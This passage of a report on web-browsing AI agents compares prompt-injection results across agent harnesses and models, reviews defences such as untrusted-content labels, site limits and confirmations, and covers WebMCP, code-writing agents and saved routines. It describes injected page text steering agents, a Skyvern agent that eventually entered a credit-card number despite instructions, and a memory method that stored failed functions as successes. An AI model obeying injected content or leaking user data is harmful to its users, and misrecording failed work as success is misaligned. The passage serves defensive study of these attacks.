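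Agent-E may lead Skyvern 2.0 simply because the tasks left in its score, which excludes those it couldn't do, are easier to defend. Agent-E was capable of only 61.3% of the tasks, compared with 85.3% for Skyvern 2.0. Multiplying these figures by the defence rates shows that each harness defended itself in about 49% of all tasks. Agent-E carried out the unsafe action in about 12% and Skyvern 2.0 in about 36%, and nearly all of that difference corresponds to tasks Agent-E couldn't do. To check how much the exclusions mattered, Wu and colleagues counted the excluded cases in the most extreme ways, and the harness still had a significant effect.

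Some pages contained the unsafe element but no text pushing the agent towards it. In the prompt-injection category, SeeAct caused harm 50.0% of the time on these pages and 49.4% of the time on pages with injected text. The researchers suggest that obvious attack text sometimes makes the model more careful. One course-selection form included a credit-card field, which an agent could treat as one more box to fill in. So part of the 33.5% comes from agents filling in whatever a form requests rather than obeying injected instructions.

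### A laboratory's own figures

The seven models in *Harness Matters* are older than those in Anthropic's card, which dates from September 2026. For browser use, Anthropic built 110 test environments with attacks it had developed against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7. The attacker had ten attempts in each environment.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, with safeguards |
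|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 0.09% |

One safeguard is a set of detectors that check incoming content for injected instructions, and the other is a classifier that stops the agent from taking dangerous actions. Of the 29 successful attempts against Fable 5.1, 21 happened after another safety system had passed the session to an older model, so the weakest model in a product can determine its risk.

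Zero successes in 110 environments is a strong result, but Anthropic wrote the attacks for a different model and did not adapt them to the safeguards. Anthropic warns that fixed test sets can give false confidence. In coding tasks, it used an attacking program trained on the 40 test scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The program succeeded in 56.9% of attempts against Fable 5.1 without the detectors. With them on, it succeeded in 12.8% of attempts and at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this attacker much stronger than a real one, who would not know the target system in advance. Coding agents may also be easier to attack than browser agents.

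Outside tests of the model alone had similar results. The security company Gray Swan built a benchmark from attacks in its public competitions, covering coding, tool use and operating a computer by screen. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded in 1.0% of cases against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others. On the screen-based tasks alone, the rate for Fable 5.1 was 4.1%.

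### Defences and what they miss

Before the model reads a page, a harness can remove text that a visitor couldn't see. This also removes useful information, because honest pages hide text too, such as the options of a closed dropdown or the label that names an icon button. The filter doesn't remove misleading text that visitors can see, such as in a review.

The evidence that filtering pages protects agents is mixed. Agent-E extracts only the parts of a page that seem relevant to the task. Wu and colleagues traced where each defence took effect and found that Agent-E stopped 79% of the web attacks when it read the page, while every other harness stopped under 20% at that stage. But when they let all of the page's elements through, on a sample of 100 attacks with GPT-4o, the share it stopped there fell only from 56.9% to 50.7%, or about five tasks. Most of Agent-E's advantage must therefore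 come from something else, possibly its use of a language model to read the extracted text and flag suspicious items.

**Marking page content as untrusted.** *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends putting outside content in a separate section of the prompt, with a label that states how far to trust it. This adds few tokens. But the label is only text, so it works only if the model has learned to follow it. It also doesn't identify which of the page's instructions are legitimate, such as the date format on a form.

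Page text can lose its "untrusted" label when one model passes its work to another. In Agent-E, one model sometimes summarised a page's malicious instruction as a step in the plan, and the next model treated that step as a trusted order. Wu and colleagues gave the planning model the user's original request for comparison. The planning stage then stopped 43.6% of the attacks that got past the reading stage, up from 19.4%. These percentages are consistent with samples of only 31 and 39 tasks, but a rise that large is probably real.

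Reminders can also stop working during a task. In one test, Skyvern 1.0 was told not to give out sensitive information and had to complete a job application with a credit-card field at the end. At first it refused to fill in the field. But it failed to notice that the form had gone through, so it kept starting again. After several rounds, it decided the field was necessary and entered the number.

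Developers can train a model to ignore instructions embedded in a page without changing the harness. Anthropic's figures without safeguards suggest that newer models resist well, but a more capable model isn't always more resistant, since the smaller Sonnet 5 did better than Fable 5.1. Resistance to one kind of attack also doesn't carry over to another. In *Harness Matters*, Claude Opus 4.5 carried out 3.3% of harmful requests from users but followed 36.0% of prompt injections. Training can't help much with the unexplained credit-card field, because there is no instruction to ignore. Too much training of this kind might also make a model ignore a form's legitimate requirements.

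One defense is to limit where the agent can act. In Anthropic's 2025 trial of a Chrome extension, users could restrict Claude to particular sites, and Anthropic blocked whole categories such as financial services, according to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*. Together with other measures, these limits cut the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. However, the agent can't do tasks on the blocked sites, and a review or advertisement on a permitted site can still carry an attack.

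Checking each action separately is a weak defence when the check has no access to the user's goal, because an injected task breaks down into ordinary clicks and form entries that each look harmless. Wu and colleagues found no web attack that stopped at this stage in the four harnesses that translate actions into browser commands by fixed rules. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests a checker that compares the planned action with the user's request. This has a better chance of catching the attack, but it adds time and cost if it uses a second model.

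The Chrome extension also required the user's confirmation before purchases and publishing. For a hotel booking, one question before payment is a minor interruption. Over a long task with many submissions, frequent questions remove much of the benefit of having an agent, and a user who sees dozens of them may stop reading them.

Confirmation also covers only the actions that trigger it. A page's script can read a text box as soon as the agent fills it in, so private data may leak before anyone presses Submit. If instructions injected into a review have already led the agent to choose a worse hotel, the request to confirm will show a real booking with the right dates and number of guests. The user has little reason to refuse unless they know which hotels the agent passed over.

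## Could agents use tools or code instead of clicking elements?

An agent that searches for a hotel by clicking has to read the page first, including any review that contains instructions aimed at the agent. If the site offered its search as a function, the agent could call it by name without finding the text box or the button.

### What a site publishes with WebMCP

WebMCP is a proposed browser feature that would let sites offer tools to agents. Engineers at Google and Microsoft wrote the Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft specification, *WebMCP*. The name comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect language models to outside tools. Ordinary MCP tools usually run on a server, while WebMCP tools run in the open page, where they can use the site's existing scripts.

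The site's script registers each tool with a name, a description in ordinary language, a schema that lists the inputs, and the function itself. The hotel site's script might contain this (the example is invented):

```
document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: 'search_hotels',
  description: 'Find available hotels by city and number of guests.',
  inputSchema: {
    type: 'object',
    properties: { city: { type: 'string' },
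                  guests: { type: 'integer' } },
    required: ['city', 'guests']
  },
  annotations: { readOnlyHint: true },
  execute: async ({ city, guests }) => listHotels(city, guests)
});
```

According to *Imperative API* (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026), a request for a page's tools returns each tool's name, description, input schema and hints, and the address of the site that registered it. The harness can put this list in the prompt, and the model replies with a tool name and arguments, such as `search_hotels` with "Paris" and 3. The browser runs the function and returns the result, which in this example could be a line of text for each hotel with its price. If the call opens a new page, the result is empty and the agent has to read that page in the usual way.

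A site can attach hints about a tool's risks, marking it as read-only, as having serious consequences (such as a payment), or as returning text that other people wrote (such as reviews). A browser could ask the user for confirmation when a tool is marked as having serious consequences. But the site sets the hints itself, so a dishonest site can leave them off.

A developer can also turn an existing form into a tool without writing a function. *Declarative API* (Klepper, 2026) describes two attributes for this, `toolname` and `tooldescription`. Once the developer adds them to the `form` element, the browser treats the form's fields as the tool's inputs. According to a post on DEV Community, Chrome by default fills in the fields and waits for the user to press the submit button. The hotel's developers couldn't use this version yet because they built their search form from a `div`.

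### One call against four steps

The table compares the two approaches on the hotel form, assuming that Search is now a real button with an identifier.

| Model reply | Acting on elements | Calling a tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | fill [14] "Paris" | `search_hotels`, "Paris", 3 |
| 2 | select "3 guests" in [16] | report the result |
| 3 | click [20] | |
| 4 | report the result | |

The tool halves the number of model calls and could also use far fewer tokens. Four steps use roughly 27,000 tokens at the 6,100 to 7,200 per step that Kwon and Lee measured on WebArena, while the tool's description and result might take a few hundred.

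A harness that accepts several actions in one reply could also finish this form in two model calls. The tool has a greater advantage when the form is hard to operate. A suggestion list that covers the dropdown, or a Search `div` with no identifier, can add steps or stop the agent from finishing, but neither affects the function call.

Supporters of WebMCP have published larger savings. In the discussion thread of W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), a review of the proposal by the web standards body's Technical Architecture Group, Idan Levin cites his own company's benchmark. Agents that worked through the page structure used about 5 to 10 times as many tokens as agents that called WebMCP tools, and took 4 to 5 times as long. Some savings are very likely, but the exact figures come from people with an interest in the result.

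### Where WebMCP stands

WebMCP is not a W3C standard. Chrome offers it through an origin trial, which lets sites sign up to use an unfinished feature with ordinary visitors. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2026) scheduled the trial for versions 149 to 156 and estimated a general release in version 157. Microsoft ran its own trial in Edge, set to expire on 17 November 2026, according to Microsoft's *WebMCP*. Google announced at its developer conference in May that Gemini in Chrome would soon support WebMCP, though Chrome for Developers' *15 updates from Google I/O 2026* (2026) gives no date.

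*Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* (Grigsby, 2026) reports that Apple's Safari team formally opposed the proposal in June. Mozilla had shown interest, and in October the proposal's editors were still changing the design to win its support. In its current thinking, published on 26 October, the W3C TAG recognised the idea's value but listed concerns to settle before release. Its members had not agreed on how much each concern mattered.

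The Safari team argues that if an agent can't use a control, the page's HTML or ARIA is at fault, and that repairing it would also help people who use screen readers. For example, replacing the hotel's Search `div` with a real `button` element fixes it for everyone. The team also argues that tools won't be as reliable as promised, because the agent still chooses a tool by interpreting its description. *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*, on hidde.blog, quotes the team's point that the specification itself offers no guarantee that a tool does what it declares.

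Some members of the TAG fear that site owners will stop maintaining accessible pages once agents no longer need them. They also worry that sites will offer functions that only agents can reach.

Supporters reply that better HTML would make a page easier to understand but would leave the agent reading, clicking and reading again. They add that many tasks, such as adding a layer in a picture editor, don't look like forms. Dominic Farolino, a Google engineer who works on the proposal, points to Apple's own Siri, which operates Mac applications through declared functions even though those applications are known for good accessibility. The supporters' argument seems stronger on efficiency, but the Safari team's is stronger on trust, since a user can watch an agent fill in a form but can't see inside a function.

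### Code that the agent writes itself

An agent doesn't have to wait for the site's owner. It can write a short program that does several steps at once, using the Playwright selectors described earlier:

```
page.get_by_label("City").fill("Paris")
page.get_by_label("Guests").select_option("3 guests")
page.locator("#go").click()
```

Code helps most with repetitive work. A loop can collect the prices of forty hotels in one step and copy each price exactly. In the office tasks that Artificial Analysis tested, using code cost a third to a half as much as working in the browser.

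The evidence on success rates is mixed. In the preliminary runs for *WebChoreArena*, GPT-5 did much worse with BrowserGym's code option than with ordinary actions. Agents do better with code when they can bypass the page and send requests to the site's programming interface (API). Hajimiri and colleagues cite *Beyond Browsing* (2025), in which agents that called APIs did substantially better on WebArena than agents that used the browser, and agents that could do both did better still. They also cite a 2026 study in which agents working from a command line matched or beat agents that used the graphical interface of business software. Both approaches need stable, documented APIs. WebArena's GitLab site has one, but a hotel chain may well keep its API private.

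### Saving routines for next time

Agents can also reuse what they learned from earlier runs. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) turns successful runs into short instructions and adds the relevant ones to later prompts. Agent Skill Induction (ASI) turns successful runs into Python functions. ReasoningBank stores brief lessons from both successes and failures.

All three methods use tokens on extra model calls, and Hajimiri and colleagues (June 2026) asked whether the agent would do better using those tokens for more steps. They compared each method, at its usual limit of ten steps, with a plain agent that had no memory, a limit of fifteen steps, and an accessibility tree pruned of duplicate text. They tested three models on 655 WebArena tasks across four sites, with three runs per model. The table gives the average success rate, with thousands of tokens per task in brackets.

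| Agent | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen 3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 15 steps, pruned tree | 44.8% (74) | 32.7% (90) | 42.1% (96) |
| AWM | 39.3% (99) | 27.0% (89) | 38.0% (115) |
| ASI | 41.0% (107) | 29.0% (100) | 40.2% (126) |
| ReasoningBank | 39.3% (83) | 24.6% (81) | 37.0% (102) |

The plain agent had the highest average with every model. The researchers controlled steps instead of tokens, so the budgets were not exactly equal. With GPT-5.4-mini, the plain agent used slightly more tokens than AWM and about 11% more than ReasoningBank.

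The extra steps account for most of the plain agent's lead. With Gemini, going from ten steps to fifteen added about four points without pruning, while pruning mainly saved tokens. But the plain agent kept up without the extra steps. Averaged over the same tasks, a ten-step agent with a pruned tree completed 42.6% using about 64,000 tokens per task. ASI, the best of the three methods, completed 41.0% using 107,000. The 1.6-point gap could be chance, so the plain agent did about as well with 40% fewer tokens.

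Two other comparisons were ties. On WebArena's forum, AWM and the fifteen-step plain agent both completed 47.5% of tasks with Gemini, though AWM used about a fifth more tokens. On WorkArena L1, which the researchers ran only with Qwen, the plain agent and ReasoningBank both completed 55.6%.

Part of the problem is that each method relies on an LLM judge to decide which runs succeeded. On the shopping site, about half of the workflows that AWM saved came from failed runs. ASI's test of each new function can also pass broken functions. With Gemini on that site, when a function failed immediately, the agent finished the task by ordinary clicking 69% of the time, and ASI then stored the broken function as a success. The saved routines could also be too specific or too vague. One function for requesting a refund always gave the reason that the product "broke after just three days of use". A saved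 workflow for buying the highest-rated product was to sort the list and take the top result, which led the agent to ignore the user's price condition.

AWM's own model calls used only about 6,000 tokens per shopping task. Most of the extra tokens came from the saved workflows, which lengthened the prompt at every later step.

These results apply to agents that learn during the test. The study didn't include a library of routines that a developer builds once, checks by hand and uses thousands of times on the same site, which would spread the work of building and checking over many more uses. WebArena's tasks also require little memory of earlier tasks. A saved routine would be more useful to an agent that books the same company's hotels every week.

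### Web$hell

*WEB$HELL* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) translates web pages into something an agent can handle like files at a command line. A program captures each page and sorts its contents into text, tables, links and actions, using fixed rules rather than a model. Each item gets an address and keeps a record of its context. For example, a price in a table keeps its row and column labels, and a clickable cell refers to the matching action.

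The agent works with a small set of commands. `retrieve` searches the web and stores the pages it finds, `grep` finds matching text in stored pages, `read` opens part of one, and `execute` carries out an action on the live page. The system then reports what changed, much as WebFovea's harness does.

This system combines a form's fields and its submit control into one action. If the hotel's developers had used a proper `form` and `button`, the agent could fill in and submit the search with a single `execute` command, much like a WebMCP call but without the site having to define a tool. Because they used a `div`, the rules would probably treat "Search" as plain text, the same fault as in BrowserGym's tree.

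Kim and colleagues first tested how well agents built to gather information from many sites could operate a single site, and vice versa. On the kind of task they weren't built for, agents scored below the average of the specialists. The researchers then compared Web$hell with three other systems that let the agent inspect pages with command-line operations such as text search. All four used GPT-5.6 Luna. Fetch-then-Explore saves cleaned text, CLI-Anything Browser runs shell commands on accessibility trees, and a hybrid system combines search, a browser and stored files.

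| Benchmark | Web$hell | Hybrid | Fetch-then-Explore | CLI-Anything Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideSearch (filling tables from many sites) | 78.2 | 73.8 | 74.5 | 66.0 |
| SealQA (questions with conflicting sources) | 72.0 | 64.6 | 66.5 | 65.0 |
| WebArena-Verified (operating sites) | 67.9 | 57.8 | 26.4 | 57.5 |
| WebWalkerQA (finding answers within one site) | 67.1 | 59.0 | 63.6 | 58.8 |
| DeepResearchBench (written reports) | 53.4 | 52.8 | 52.7 | 52.8 |
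| DeepWeb-Bench (calculations from many sources) | 31.1 | 28.4 | 28.3 | 26.6 |

The scores use different scales, so they are comparable only within a row. Web$hell came first in every row, though its lead on written reports is negligible. On WebArena-Verified it completed about 80 more of the 789 tasks than the hybrid. Across WebArena-Verified and WebWalkerQA, it averaged 15 turns per task and the hybrid averaged 24, but it cost only slightly less, at $0.022 per task against $0.024. Fetch-then-Explore did badly on WebArena-Verified because cleaned text leaves out most of the controls.

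However, the table has no ordinary browser agent. The first set of tests included a simpler agent with a search tool, full accessibility trees and normal browser actions, which completed 74.0% of 100 sampled WebArena-Verified tasks. The six-point gap between it and Web$hell is within the error of a sample that small, so Web$hell may be just as good at operating sites, but the results don't show that it is better. Web$hell's clearest advantage is probably cost, since the simpler agent often read the same page twice, once as text and once as a tree.

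### Will agents keep clicking?

Clicking through a site element by element usually takes more model calls than using tools, which raises the cost and gives errors more chances to accumulate. Suppose that each click or tool call is right 95% of the time. A booking that takes 20 separate actions would then succeed about 36% of the time, and one that takes five tool calls about 77%. Tools also avoid failures from misplaced clicks, lost keyboard focus and dropdowns that don't appear in a screenshot, but they introduce other errors, such as choosing the wrong tool. W3C TAG notes that success still depends on the model and on how well the site's developers describe each tool. A tool can also return a confirmation for a booking that the site never saved, just as a page can display one.

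The main argument for clicking is that most sites offer no tools. In a June 2026 snapshot, Web Platform DX's *Form-associated WebMCP attributes* found the form version on about 0.000% of page loads. Farolino counted more than 172 million registrations of JavaScript tools during the Chrome trial by August, compared with about 20,000 for forms. But a script can register its tools again each time a page loads, so a modest number of busy sites could account for the JavaScript total. Adoption could rise quickly where one company runs many shops. Yoav Weiss, who is adding WebMCP to Shopify's storefronts, lists tools for searching the catalogue, managing orders and choosing product variants. An agent still has to open a site to learn whether it has any tools (Chrome for Developers, 2026).

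Even on a site with tools, an agent can call only the functions that the owner chose to publish. A hotel chain has a good reason to publish a search tool but much less reason to publish one for cancelling a booking or claiming a refund. A customer who wants to do either will probably still need an agent that can find the right link and click it. Agents also have to deal with cookie dialogs, login pages and forms that nobody has updated for years. Web$hell and saved routines still operate the page's controls underneath, so they depend on the same ability.
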